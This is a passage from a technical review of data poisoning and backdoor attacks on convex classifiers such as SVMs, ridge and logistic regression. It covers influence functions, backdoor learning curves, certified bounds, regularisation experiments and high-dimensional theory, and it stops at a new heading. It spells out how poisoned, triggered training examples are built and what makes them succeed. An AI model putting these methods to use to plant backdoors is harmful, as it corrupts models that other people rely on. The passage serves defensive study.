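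Their method covers backdoor attackers who change training and test inputs together. It simplifies the problem by bounding how far an attacker can move each similarity value, so it may fail to certify a safe prediction. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) certifies predictions against attackers who change labels and needs no such simplification. Neither certificate covers the usual backdoor attacker, who both adds a trigger and changes the label. The programs also grow with the number of labelled training examples, which limits them to small training sets.

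### Following the gradient through an SVM

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues used a method that required less computation. They started from one poisoned point and moved it step by step in whichever direction most increased the SVM's loss on held-out data, without trying to find the best possible poison.

Finding the direction in which to move a poisoned training point requires knowing how the trained SVM changes as the point moves. Each training example has a coefficient between 0 and C in the SVM's score. The optimality conditions sort the examples into three groups. Examples with a margin above 1 have a coefficient of 0, those with a margin below 1 have a coefficient of C, and those with a margin of exactly 1 can have any coefficient in between. If the poisoned point moves only slightly, every example stays in its group. The coefficients at 0 and C then stay fixed, and the others must adjust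 to keep their examples' margins at exactly 1. This gives one linear equation per adjusting coefficient, plus one for the intercept, and solving them gives the change in the SVM.

After each small step, Biggio and colleagues updated the SVM's exact solution and computed a new direction. They stopped when the held-out loss no longer rose noticeably. The method needs only the derivatives of the similarity function, so it also works for kernel SVMs. The attacker can adjust a real input, such as an image, without computing the kernel's implicit features.

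They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits, with a linear SVM at C = 1 and only 100 training images. Each attack started from an image of one digit labelled as the other. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the test error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%, far more than the mislabelled image did before they altered it. The attack also changed the image visibly. A 7 labelled as a 1 lost the slant of its lower stroke and looked more like a 1.

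These numbers come from a setting that favours the attacker, who knew the training data and controlled about 1% of it. With 784 pixels and 100 images, the clean data also only weakly constrain a linear classifier's weights in many directions.

The attacker's problem is not convex, even though the learner's is. The held-out loss can have many local peaks as a function of the poisoned point's position, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. Biggio and colleagues' method found good peaks on two-dimensional data, where they could compute the loss at every position, which is encouraging but proves little about 784 dimensions. The damage done by an attack found this way is therefore a lower bound on the worst damage possible.

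### Whether linear classifiers need all this

Error-raising attacks on linear classifiers can do without much of this computation. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021) placed each poisoned point where examples of one class are densest and gave it the label of the other class. The attacker can find such a place by estimating density from held-out data, without the training set or any retraining. They also built each point as a mixture of 15 to 30 real images, so the attacker optimises one weight per image instead of 784 pixel values for a digit or 3,072 for a colour photograph.

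On pairs of digits and of CIFAR-10 photographs, this shortcut did about as much damage as the two-level attacks, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. It was also much faster. Making 100 poisoned digits against a linear SVM at C = 1 took about two minutes with the two-level method and 11 seconds with the shortcut. Making 75 poisoned frog and ship photographs against logistic regression took 4.7 hours with the two-level method and 9 seconds with the shortcut.

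The training sets held only 300 or 400 examples, and the attacker controlled up to a fifth of the data. At that level, mislabelled points in the middle of a class badly damage any linear boundary, and their exact position may matter less than it would for a single point. The shortcut also doesn't explain why the model changed or how much worse the damage could get. The optimality conditions help answer those questions, even when an attacker doesn't need them.

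### Influence functions

The derivative above also measures the effect of a single training example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to machine learning, though statisticians had developed the idea in the 1970s. Give one training example z a small extra weight ε, so that the objective becomes F(w) + εL(z, w). The direct effect on the gradient is ∇L(z, w*), and therefore

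dw*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w*)

By the chain rule, the loss on a test input z′ changes at the rate

−∇L(z′, w*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w*)

This rate is the influence function. Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the rate by −1/n therefore estimates the effect of training without z.

An example has a large influence if the model fits it badly or if it pulls the weights in a direction where the other examples vary little. A poisoned example with a false label and a trigger on an unused feature meets both conditions.

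Koh and Liang compared the estimates with actual retraining for logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits. For the 500 examples with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also used the formula to attack a convex head that separated dogs from fish. For each test image, they altered one of the 1,800 training images too slightly for a person to see, and this flipped the answer on 335 of the 591 test images. Altering ten training images per test image flipped all but one. The alterations pushed the training images in directions where the network's features vary little, directions that a backdoor can also use. The method is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 SVM attack, which Biggio and colleagues derived without mentioning influence.

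Influence functions are harder to apply to the SVM because the hinge loss has no second derivative at its corner, a margin of 1, and a second derivative of zero everywhere else. The Hessian therefore doesn't reflect how close an example is to the corner, where the example stops affecting the weights. When Koh and Liang set the derivatives at the corner to zero, the influence function badly overestimated the effect of removing examples. They then kept the SVM's trained weights but computed influence with a close, smooth approximation of the hinge, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining. An approximation a hundred times looser still gave 0.91. Biggio and colleagues avoid the problem because their three groups of examples track the corner directly, but their derivative holds only until an example changes group.

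### The backdoor learning curve and its slope

Cinà and colleagues applied the same derivative to all the poisoned examples together. They gave the loss on the poison a weight β:

clean loss + β · poison loss + λ · penalty

The weight β on the poisoned examples ranges from 0, where the learner ignores them, to 1, where they count as much as any others. Training at each β gives a classifier w*(β). The backdoor learning curve plots this classifier's loss on triggered test inputs as a function of β, with the target class treated as the correct label. If the curve drops early, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples have little weight.

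The backdoor learning slope summarises the start of the curve. The derivative of the weights is −H⁻¹ times the gradient of the poison loss, and multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on triggered test inputs gives the derivative of the curve. At β = 0 this equals the sum of the influence functions over all pairs of a poisoned training example and a triggered test input. Cinà and colleagues then rescaled it:

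θ = −(2/π) · arctan(derivative of the curve at β = 0)

The minus sign makes the slope θ positive when the loss falls, and the arctangent keeps it between −1 and 1. A slope near 1 means that the model starts to learn the backdoor very quickly, and a slope near 0 means that it hardly responds.

In the two-feature example, the curve's starting point is the model trained without the poison's influence, with w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 0.9/(0.9 + λ). The loss on a triggered negative is (1 + w₁ − t·w₂)², and the derivative of the curve at β = 0 is

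−0.2 (1 + w₁)² · [1/(0.9 + λ) + t²/λ]

The first term in the brackets comes from lowering w₁, which is limited by the clean data. The second comes from raising w₂, which is limited only by the penalty. At t = 1 and λ = 0.01 the two terms are 1.1 and 100, the derivative is −80 and the slope is 0.99. At λ = 1 they are 0.53 and 1, the derivative is −0.66 and the slope is 0.37. The table gives the slopes for all five cases in the earlier table, along with the trigger weight that the derivative predicts at β = 1 and the trigger weight after training.

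| t | λ | Slope θ | Predicted w₂ | Actual w₂ | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 19.9 | 1.79 | works |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.90 | 0.90 | works |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.13 | fails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.23 | works |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.99 | 1.64 | fails |

The three working attacks have the three highest slopes. The slope ranks the cases correctly because, with the poison share φ fixed, it depends mainly on φt²/λ, and the attack works when φt²/λ exceeds w₁. But no threshold on the slope guarantees that an attack will succeed. The slope also depends on how the loss is scaled. Halving the squared loss and the penalty leaves the trained weights unchanged but lowers the slope at t = 1 and λ = 1 from 0.37 to 0.20. Slopes are therefore easier to compare across settings of one classifier than between classifiers with different losses.

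The clean model is the only model needed to compute the slope for each setting of λ or γ. An owner choosing among 50 settings can compute 50 slopes without retraining on poisoned data. They still need examples of poisoned and triggered inputs, so they must guess what the trigger might look like.

### When the poison share is large

The slope describes only what happens when the poison first receives weight, and the table shows that extrapolating from it in a straight line can be very inaccurate. In the first row, the predicted weight on the trigger is 11 times too large, and the predicted loss on triggered inputs at β = 1 is about −76, although a squared loss cannot be negative. The error arises because the Hessian at β = 0 leaves out the poisoned examples. Once the trigger's weight is large enough to fit them, their loss penalizes further growth, which the derivative does not take into account.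 In the example, the overestimate is a factor of roughly 1 + φt²/λ, so the estimate is worst for the most effective attacks.

An analyst who starts from a poisoned model and uses influence functions to estimate the effect of removing examples will usually underestimate it. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed 1,700 groups of examples, one at a time, from each of several data sets and retrained logistic regression after each removal. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data. Influence functions ranked the groups' effects well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimated changes to the model were usually smaller than the actual ones.

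The underestimate can lead a model's owner to conclude wrongly that the poisoned examples had little to do with the backdoor. For the poisoned model in the first row, the influence function predicts that removing all the poison would lower the trigger's weight only from 1.79 to 1.63, and a negative example with the trigger would still score about +0.66. Retraining without the poison brings the weight to zero and the score to −0.99.

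One Newton step gives a better estimate for groups. It replaces H with the Hessian of the data left after the removal. For squared loss the result is exact, because the objective is quadratic and one step reaches its minimum. In the example, it gives the correct weights in both directions. Koh and colleagues found that it was also accurate for logistic regression on most of their data, but it requires a new matrix inversion for every group.

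Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed a correction that needs less computation: take a Newton step for the removal of each example separately, then add up the results. For logistic regression, this only requires multiplying each influence by a factor that depends on how much that example alone contributes to the curvature. On image, email and audio datasets with many features relative to examples, the corrected estimates closely matched the results of retraining, while ordinary influence functions were less accurate, especially under weak regularisation. In one test, they added a picture of a car labelled as a truck, and the corrected method estimated the effect of removing it much more accurately than ordinary influence functions did.

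That test involved one poisoned example, but backdoor poison usually comes in groups that share a trigger. If the training set in the example has 1,000 points, 100 of them poisoned, the correction raises each poisoned point's influence by about 1%, whereas a factor of 11 is needed. Removing any one of these points changes little while the other 99 remain. Rubinstein and Hopkins's accuracy theorem assumes that different examples contribute curvature in mostly unrelated directions, and a shared trigger violates this assumption.

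*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), by the same two researchers, proves how the errors grow for logistic regression on Gaussian data when k of n examples with d features are removed. For a random group, the Newton step's error is on the order of kd/n², ignoring logarithms. If d is much larger than k, the influence function's error is about √(d/k) times larger. The theorem requires k and d to be much smaller than √n, which for 10,000 examples means far fewer than 100 poisoned ones. The researchers expect similar scaling for larger random groups, but a backdoor attacker's examples are not a random group.

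With a convex classifier, an analyst can get the exact learning curve by training at β = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which takes ten training runs. Computing only the slope avoids those runs, but a high slope is best treated as a reason to compute the rest of the curve.

### Bounds on the damage

Convexity also lets an analyst bound what an unknown attack could do. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) considers a learner who discards outliers and then trains on the rest. The attacker adds εn poisoned points to n clean ones to raise the error on ordinary inputs.

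Their bound starts from the fact that losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data is at most the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The learner minimises this combined loss, so its value cannot exceed what any fixed weight vector w would give. And against a fixed w, the attacker can do no better than to put every poisoned point at the one permitted position where the loss is highest. For every w, then, the average loss on the clean data after poisoning is at most

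U(w) = clean loss of w + ε · highest loss of w on any permitted point

Each w gives a valid bound, and since U is convex, an algorithm can find the w that gives the lowest one. The algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues alternates between finding the worst point for the current w and adjusting w to it. The points it collects form an actual attack, and the gap between the combined loss under this attack and the bound shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned points grows. This largely answers the objection that the attacker's problem is not convex, because the bound covers even the attacks that gradient ascent might miss, provided that the clean training data represent the test data well and that discarding outliers does not change the clean data much.

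"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first tests an idealised defence that knows the true centre of each class. With 30% poison, no attack tested raised a linear SVM's test error above 4% on images of the digits 1 and 7 or of dogs and fish, and the certified limits were 7% and 10% respectively. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive or negative, which left the attacker a lot of room within the region the defence permits.

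In practice, a defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may already contain poison. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift the estimated centres and get far more extreme points past the filter, and the error on the digits reached 40%. The guarantee also weakens, because the permitted region now depends on the poison and the set of permitted attacks is no longer convex. For non-convex models the bound fails, since an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum.

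The bound limits errors on clean inputs only, so a classifier can satisfy it and still have a backdoor. In the two-feature example, suppose a linear SVM accepts training points with both features between −1 and 1, and the attacker adds 10 poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 have zero loss on clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any permitted point, so the average clean loss after poisoning is at most 10 × 2 / 100 = 0.2. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so at most 20% of clean examples can be misclassified. But the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 also have zero clean loss, and they misclassify every negative example with a trigger of strength 1.

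### Data sets on which known attacks do little

The difference between the digits and the film reviews led Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, to ask whether some data sets are naturally hard to poison. They criticised earlier tests for using very small data sets, poisoned points that could not occur in real data, or too few data sets and models. They then ran four leading error-raising attacks at 3% poison, without any defence. The attacks mostly did similar damage on any given data set, but the damage varied greatly from one data set to another. For the linear SVM, the strongest attack had these effects:

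| Data set | Error before | Increase, in points | Separation / spread | Separation / permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

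They explain this with the last two columns. They score every input with the clean classifier and measure the distance between the two classes' average scores. Dividing this distance by the spread of scores within a class shows how cleanly the classes separate. Dividing it by the range of scores that a permitted poisoned point could have shows how large the separation is compared with what an attacker can use. Attacks do little when both ratios are high. For a simplified classifier on one-dimensional Gaussian data, they proved what the best possible attack achieves. For general data, they proved that the loss after an attack is at most the clean loss plus ε times the loss of a point at the far end of the permitted range.

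A classifier's error before poisoning is a poor predictor of how much an attack will raise it. The Adult dataset had by far the highest initial error, but the attacks barely increased it. Removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary lowered the initial error to 0.2%, and the attacks still added 33 percentage points.

The two ratios correlate well with vulnerability across these data sets, though Suya, Zhang and colleagues note that they have not shown causation. In one of their experiments, improving only one ratio did not protect the classifier. Filtering outliers from Enron raised the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the value for the digits 4 and 9, but the first ratio stayed at 1.18 and the attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. In another experiment, a linear classifier separated trucks from ships using the outputs of a neural network as features.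 Longer training and a deeper architecture improved these features, which raised both ratios and reduced the damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between each ratio and the increase in error.

These results cover only the best attacks known in 2023, so a stronger attack could still harm a data set that looks safe. They also cover only error on ordinary inputs. Two digits can be easy to tell apart even when an attacker can plant a backdoor in pixels that are always black in ordinary images.

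## Experiments on regularisation, poison share and trigger size

Cinà and colleagues trained all four convex classifiers on images to find out what makes a backdoor easy to learn. They varied the regularisation strength λ and, for a kernel SVM, the width parameter γ, both of which the model's owner controls. They also varied the poison share and the trigger, which the attacker controls. They published their first results in 2021, in a workshop paper and a preprint, and a journal version with more data and larger triggers in 2024.

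### Tasks, settings and triggers

Each task had two classes, 1,500 training images and 500 test images. The tasks came from three data sets:

- MNIST, which consists of greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. The pairs were 7 and 1, 3 and 0, and 5 and 2, chosen because the classifiers were most accurate on them.
- CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. The pairs were airplane and frog, bird and dog, and airplane and truck.
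- Imagenette, larger photographs from ten classes. The pairs were tench (a fish) and truck, cassette player and church, and tench and parachute.

The digit classifiers worked on raw pixels. For the photographs, the classifiers were convex heads on a frozen AlexNet.

Cinà and colleagues tested each linear classifier with ten values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 100, or from 0.00001 to 100 on Imagenette. For the RBF SVM, they combined ten values of λ between 0.1 and 100 with five values of γ, for 50 settings. The γ values ran from 0.0005 to 0.05 on MNIST and were lower on the photographs. The λ values apply to a summed loss, and dividing them by 1,500 gives the equivalent values for an averaged loss. Some of the published plots extend well beyond this grid, up to λ = 100,000 for photographs, or about 67 for an averaged loss.

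The trigger for digits was a random 3 × 3 patch in the lower right corner, and for CIFAR-10 an 8 × 8 patch in the same place. On Imagenette it was a faint pattern over the whole image, with capped intensity. The stronger attacks used a 6 × 6 patch for digits and a 16 × 16 patch for CIFAR-10, which covers a quarter of the image. On Imagenette they raised the intensity cap from 10, which is almost imperceptible, to 75.

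The attacker wanted triggered images from each class to be classified as the other. One trigger cannot do this to a linear classifier, so each class had its own patch. The default poison share was 10%, or 150 images, which gives each trigger 75 images if they are split evenly. An attacker who cared about only one class could use the same trigger in all 150, so this design probably understates how well the usual one-directional attack works.

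### What speeds up learning

The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images as the weight β on the poisoned examples rises from 0 to 1. Weaker regularisation made the curve fall sooner for every classifier. The 2021 workshop version of Cinà and colleagues also gives attack success rates at the end of the curve, where the poison has full weight:

| Task | Classifier | Strong λ | Attack success | Weak λ | Attack success |
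|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 7 and 1 | Logistic regression | 10 | 28% | 0.01 | 96% |
| Digits 7 and 1 | Linear SVM | 100 | 19% | 0.1 | 96% |
| Digits 7 and 1 | Ridge classifier | 1,000 | 3% | 1 | 100% |
| Airplane and frog | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 42% | 0.1 | 93% |
| Airplane and frog | Linear SVM | 10,000 | 32% | 0.1 | 92% |
| Airplane and frog | Ridge classifier | 10,000 | 27% | 100 | 95% |

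The other four pairs of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs gave similar results. Across all six pairs, the attack succeeded on 2% to 45% of triggered images under strong regularisation and on 85% to 100% under weak regularisation.

The resistant settings are far from the usual defaults. The widely used library scikit-learn defaults to C = 1 for an SVM, which is λ = 1 on this scale, and to a penalty of 1 for its ridge classifier. At λ = 1, the ridge classifier for 7 and 1 gave every triggered digit the attacker's label. An owner who keeps the default is therefore likely to end up with a vulnerable model.

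A larger poison share also made the curves steeper. Cinà and colleagues compared shares of 1%, 10% and 20% (15, 150 and 300 images). Part of this effect follows from the definition of the curve, because the poison loss is a sum over the poisoned images, so 150 images at β = 0.1 carry the same total weight as 15 at β = 1. Less predictably, the loss on clean test images hardly changed, even at 20% poison, as long as the classifier was flexible enough. Weakly regularised classifiers also learned the backdoor quickly from a small share.

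Larger or more visible triggers also sped up learning, especially when regularisation was weak. The two-feature example gives a rough idea of how much trigger size should matter. In that example, a ridge classifier learns the trigger when φt² exceeds λw₁, with λ on the averaged scale, and w₁ is close to 1 when the classifier fits clean data well. If the pixels of a 3 × 3 patch take random values between 0 and 1 and the corner is otherwise black, the patch has a squared length of about 3. If each trigger appears in 5% of the training set, φt² is about 0.15, so the classifier should learn the trigger when λ is below about 0.15, or 225 on the summed scale.

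This is consistent with the table, where the attack on the ridge classifier for 7 and 1 worked at λ = 1 and failed at λ = 1,000. A 6 × 6 patch has four times the squared length, which would raise the threshold to about λ = 900. Both thresholds are probably too high, because the two triggers occupy the same corner and require opposite changes to the same weights. The fourfold increase should still roughly hold, so an owner would need about four times as much regularisation to resist a patch with sides twice as long.

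For the RBF SVM, a smaller γ flattened the curves and left a higher loss on triggered images, because an image and its triggered copy are nearly identical under a wide kernel. At γ = 0.0005, their similarity is at least 0.98 even with a 6 × 6 patch.

### Settings that are accurate and resistant

Cinà and colleagues then looked for settings that keep the classifier accurate and still defeat the attack. They fixed the poison share at 10% and, for each setting, plotted clean accuracy and attack success against the backdoor learning slope, which measures how steeply the curve falls at β = 0. At low slopes, attack success was low, while clean accuracy was still high over a wide range of settings. They also retrained the RBF SVM on poisoned data at each combination of λ and γ, for the class pairs airplane/frog and tench/truck. Large λ and small γ again gave high accuracy and low attack success,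 and λ mattered more than γ.

They argue that the region exists because a classifier has to become more complex to learn the backdoor on top of the original task, and strong regularisation prevents this. They advise regularising as much as possible while accuracy remains acceptable. Some theory for high-dimensional data contradicts their account of the effect of regularisation, but in these experiments the effect had the same direction for all the classifiers.

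With larger triggers, fewer settings combined high clean accuracy with low attack success. This held for a 6 × 6 patch on digits, a 16 × 16 patch on CIFAR-10 and an intensity cap of 75 on Imagenette.

The region also protects less on photographs than on digits. In the table, the strongly regularised classifiers for airplane and frog gave the attacker's label to between 27% and 42% of triggered images. If the trigger had no effect, a classifier with a clean accuracy above 90% would mislabel fewer than 10%. So strong regularisation weakened the backdoor without removing it, and a success rate of one in three may be enough for an attacker who can try several times.

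A regularised model can also have high clean accuracy and still make many more mistakes than the best available model. In the 2021 experiments, clean accuracy was above 90% at every setting except one, the RBF SVM with γ = 0.05 and λ = 10, which reached only 75%. But 90% is low for telling a 7 from a 1. Suya, Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 1.2% for a linear SVM on that pair, so a classifier with 91% accuracy makes more than seven times as many mistakes. The journal version describes the loss of accuracy as negligible for suitable settings, which may well be true on easy tasks. An owner should still compare the regularised model with the best available one, not with a fixed threshold.

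### A sentence that points the wrong way

Cinà and colleagues place the resistant region for linear classifiers at low regularisation in one sentence of the preprint, which they kept in the journal version. This would reverse the advice, but it is almost certainly a mistake. All six linear classifiers in the table above resisted the attack better under strong regularisation, and the learning curves and the conclusion of the journal version agree.

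The likely cause is a confusion between λ and C, since regularisation gets stronger as λ rises but weaker as C rises. The 2021 workshop version puts the best trade-off at small λ and small γ and calls such a classifier strongly regularised, which makes sense only if λ stands for C. On a poster for the same workshop, Cinà and colleagues wrote that the accurate and robust classifiers are those with small C and small γ. The journal version corrects the wording to a high λ for the RBF SVM, but not in the preceding sentence about linear classifiers.

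### How the weights change

To test the explanation by complexity, Cinà and colleagues followed the weight vector as β rose from 0 to 1. They used two measures, where w₀ is the weight vector without poison and w_β is the weight vector at a given β:

ρ = ‖w_β‖

ν = ½ (1 − cos of the angle between w₀ and w_β)

The first measure, ρ, is the length of the weight vector, which the ridge penalty limits. The second, ν, measures how far the vector has turned. It is 0 if the direction is unchanged, 0.5 if the new weights are at right angles to the old ones and 1 if they point the opposite way.

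In the two-feature example with t = 1 and λ = 0.01, the weights are (0.99, 0) without poison and (0.97, 1.79) with it. So ρ rises from 0.99 to 2.04, and ν reaches 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees. The classifier has kept its old weight almost unchanged and added a new one at right angles to it. Adding a component at right angles always makes a vector longer, which is why a linear classifier usually has to grow its weights to learn a trigger in an unused direction.

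At λ = 1, where the attack fails, ρ falls slightly, from 0.47 to 0.43, and ν reaches only 0.02. Cinà and colleagues defined both measures expecting them to grow with β, but a failed attack can shrink the weights, as it does here.

The image experiments followed the pattern of the successful attack. ρ increased as the linear classifiers learned the backdoor. In the 2021 plots for the digits 7 and 1, ρ reached roughly 40 for logistic regression, 10 for the linear SVM and 5 for the ridge classifier, and ν reached between 0.2 and 0.3. The digits 5 and 2 were an exception. Cinà and colleagues report that the classifier for this pair was already quite complex without poison, so learning the backdoor did not make it more complex.

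The RBF SVM, by contrast, learned the backdoor without much growth in ρ when γ was large and λ was small. To see why, suppose that γ is so large that every training image resembles only itself. A weakly regularised SVM then needs one kernel function for each image, with a coefficient of about 1, and the squared length of its weight vector equals the number of images. Adding 150 poisoned images to 1,350 clean ones raises the length from 36.7 to 38.7, an increase of about 5%. The increase is small because the classifier already fits every clean image separately. Such a classifier would be useless on new images, but a moderate γ has some of the same effect. When γ is small, the RBF SVM acts almost like a linear classifier and also needs a longer weight vector to learn the backdoor.

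These measurements support the explanation for linear classifiers. Comparing ρ before and after poisoning is informative, but a single value is little help in judging whether a model has a backdoor. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier without an intercept doubles ρ but changes none of its answers. The three losses also lead to very different lengths on the same task, so a length of 10 may be large for one classifier and small for another.

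### Small tasks and a fixed trigger

Two-class tasks with 1,500 images are easy to repeat and analyse, but they may make the resistant region look larger than it would be on other tasks. Cinà and colleagues selected the digit pairs for high clean accuracy. The clean classes in such pairs lie far apart, so even a heavily penalised classifier separates them. A harder task needs finer distinctions, and a strong penalty stops the classifier from learning those as well as the trigger. The nine pairs cover three kinds of image, which makes it somewhat less likely that the results depend on a lucky choice, but the convex classifiers were tested only on two-class tasks. The ten-class experiments in the journal version used only neural networks.

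The training sets are also small relative to the number of weights. The digits have 784 pixels, so a classifier trained on 1,350 clean images has fewer than two per weight. If the loss is summed over the images and λ stays the same, a larger training set would give the clean data more influence relative to the penalty, so the classifier could remain accurate at larger values of λ. But if the poisoned share stayed at 10%, the number of poisoned images would also grow, and the attack would become stronger. Cinà and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set, so their values of λ are not a guide for other data sets.

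An attacker who knows that the owner regularises heavily can also respond, for example by using a larger trigger, which shrank the region in the experiments. An owner who chooses λ by testing against an 8 × 8 patch therefore has no assurance against a larger one. Larger triggers are easier to notice. A 6 × 6 patch covers 4.6% of a digit image and may pass unnoticed in a large data set, but few people would overlook a patch covering a quarter of a photograph. It is therefore safer to test against the strongest trigger that could plausibly get past whoever checks the data.

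Cinà and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses a stronger trigger after training than in the poisoned data. If the attacker can scale the trigger up enough, any positive weight on it lets the attack succeed against a linear classifier. The attack fails in the two-feature example with t = 1 and λ = 1, where the weights are 0.41 and 0.13, but a trigger of strength 3.2 after training would still flip a negative input. Maximum pixel brightness limits this on images, but a spammer can repeat a word in an email as often as they like.

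Cinà and colleagues also kept the patch in one position. The lower right corner of a digit image is nearly always black, and a direction that the clean digits don't use is the best case for the attacker. A patch in the middle of the image would share pixels with the strokes of the digits. *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of backdoor triggers in image classification, covers position and colour as well as size and poison share, but it tests pretrained neural networks such as ResNet and VGG. For convex classifiers, the experiments of Cinà and colleagues don't show how much of the region depends on the trigger's position.

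### Using the slope to choose settings

In the preprint, Cinà and colleagues suggested that the slope could speed up the search for good settings, because computing it requires no training on poisoned data. They dropped the point about speed from the journal version but still recommended the slope to designers choosing settings.

Using the slope saves at most half of the training, because the owner still has to train a clean model at every setting to measure its accuracy. It saves almost nothing for the ridge classifier, where training means solving one system of linear equations and computing the slope means solving another of the same size. The slope helps most with logistic regression on large data sets, where training takes many steps.

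For an SVM, neither the slope nor influence functions reflect how strongly the clean data constrain the weights unless the analyst smooths the hinge loss.

Within one classifier and task, attack success rose with the slope, and results from the retrained RBF SVMs confirmed that the settings with low slopes were the resistant ones. Slopes were not comparable across classifiers, however. For the digits 7 and 1, they extended down to about 10⁻⁷ for the ridge classifier but only to about 10⁻⁴ for logistic regression, so no single cut-off could separate safe from unsafe settings for both.

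Cinà and colleagues go further and take a slope near 0 to mean that a classifier does not learn the trigger and is very robust. This interpretation fails in the two-feature example with a strong trigger (t = 3) and a heavy penalty (λ = 100), where the slope is 0.013 but the attack succeeds on every negative input. The penalty makes both weights tiny, so the loss barely changes as the classifier learns the poison, but a negative input with the trigger still scores just above zero.

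A low slope is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist settings for one classifier, but the owner should retrain the shortlisted models on poisoned data and count how many triggered inputs change class. With 1,500 images and a convex loss, each run takes little compute, so the owner can try several trigger sizes and poison shares. The owner can then rely on the settings that still resist the backdoor at the largest sizes and shares tested.

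## Exact theory for high-dimensional data

Cinà and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 784 weights on 1,500 images, about two images per weight. Classical statistics mostly studies the case where the number of features p stays fixed while the number of samples n grows without limit, so the trained weights converge to the values that an infinite data set would give. With two images per weight, the weights can end up far from those values, and this changes how a backdoor behaves.

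The proportional regime preserves the difference in the limit. Both p and n grow, but their ratio p/n stays at a constant κ, which is 0.52 for the digits. With n training samples, each weight has an error of roughly 1/√n. Each error vanishes as n grows, but the squares of all p errors add up to roughly p/n, which stays constant.

Suppose the inputs are noise, with independent standard normal features, and the labels are coin flips. The best weights are all zero, but a ridge classifier with a negligible penalty learns weights with a squared length of κ/(1 − κ). With 100 samples per feature (κ = 0.01), the squared length is about 0.01, which has little effect. With two samples per feature (κ = 0.5), it is 1, so the scores of new inputs have a standard deviation of 1, as large as the labels. As κ approaches 1, the length grows without bound, because the classifier then has barely enough weights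 to fit every random label.

The noise comes mostly from directions in which the sample happens to vary little. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but at κ = 0.5 the sample variance ranges from about 0.09 to 2.9. Least squares divides by the sample variance, so it magnifies chance patterns where that variance is small.

### A trigger planted in noise

Flynn and Granziol (2025, revised January 2026) worked out what a ridge classifier learns from backdoor poison in this regime. Their clean data are the noise just described, which Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calls random data with random labels. The attacker poisons a share φ of the training set by adding αv to −1 examples and relabelling them +1.

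Adding the trigger αv to a new input x gives the score w·x + α(w·v). In the limit, the second term is constant. The first term is normally distributed with mean zero and variance ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The attack success rate is therefore Φ(α(w·v) / ‖w‖), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

When the penalty is negligible and samples far outnumber features, Flynn and Granziol's formula for the mean reduces to 2α²φ/(1 + α²φ). With φ = 0.05 and α = 4, α²φ is 0.8 and the mean is 0.89.

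This appears to be twice the correct value. Under the formula, a strong trigger would push the mean score towards 2, although every poisoned example has the label 1. The doubling comes from a step in the proof that treats the contributions of the original labels as cancelling because +1 and −1 are equally common. But every input that carries the trigger was originally labelled −1, so their contributions don't cancel. The closed form that Flynn and colleagues published in May 2026 gives exactly half the earlier value when the clean classes have the same mean. In the example that is 0.44, or 0.49 if the classifier also has an unpenalised intercept.

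With this correction, the weight that the classifier puts on the trigger is

w·v = φα / (1 + λ′ + φα²)

Here λ′ = λ/τ is an effective penalty, with τ = 1 − κ/(1 + λ′), so a given λ has a stronger effect when samples are scarce. If κ is below 1 and λ is negligible, λ′ is zero and κ drops out of the formula, so the trigger causes the same average shift with two samples per feature as with a hundred.

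The noise around that average is very different. At φ = 0.05 and α = 4, the attack succeeds on 99.9% of triggered inputs with 100 samples per feature but on 67% with two, where chance would give 50%. The cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the trigger also falls from 0.75 to 0.11.

Flynn and Granziol also tested a linear model on real digits. They put a 2 × 2 cross in the corner of 10% of the MNIST images that did not show a 0, relabelled them as 0 and trained softmax regression, the many-class version of logistic regression. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.2% to 87.8%. Adding the cross worked on 79.8% of the images that both the clean and the poisoned model classified correctly.

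### Two classes and other losses

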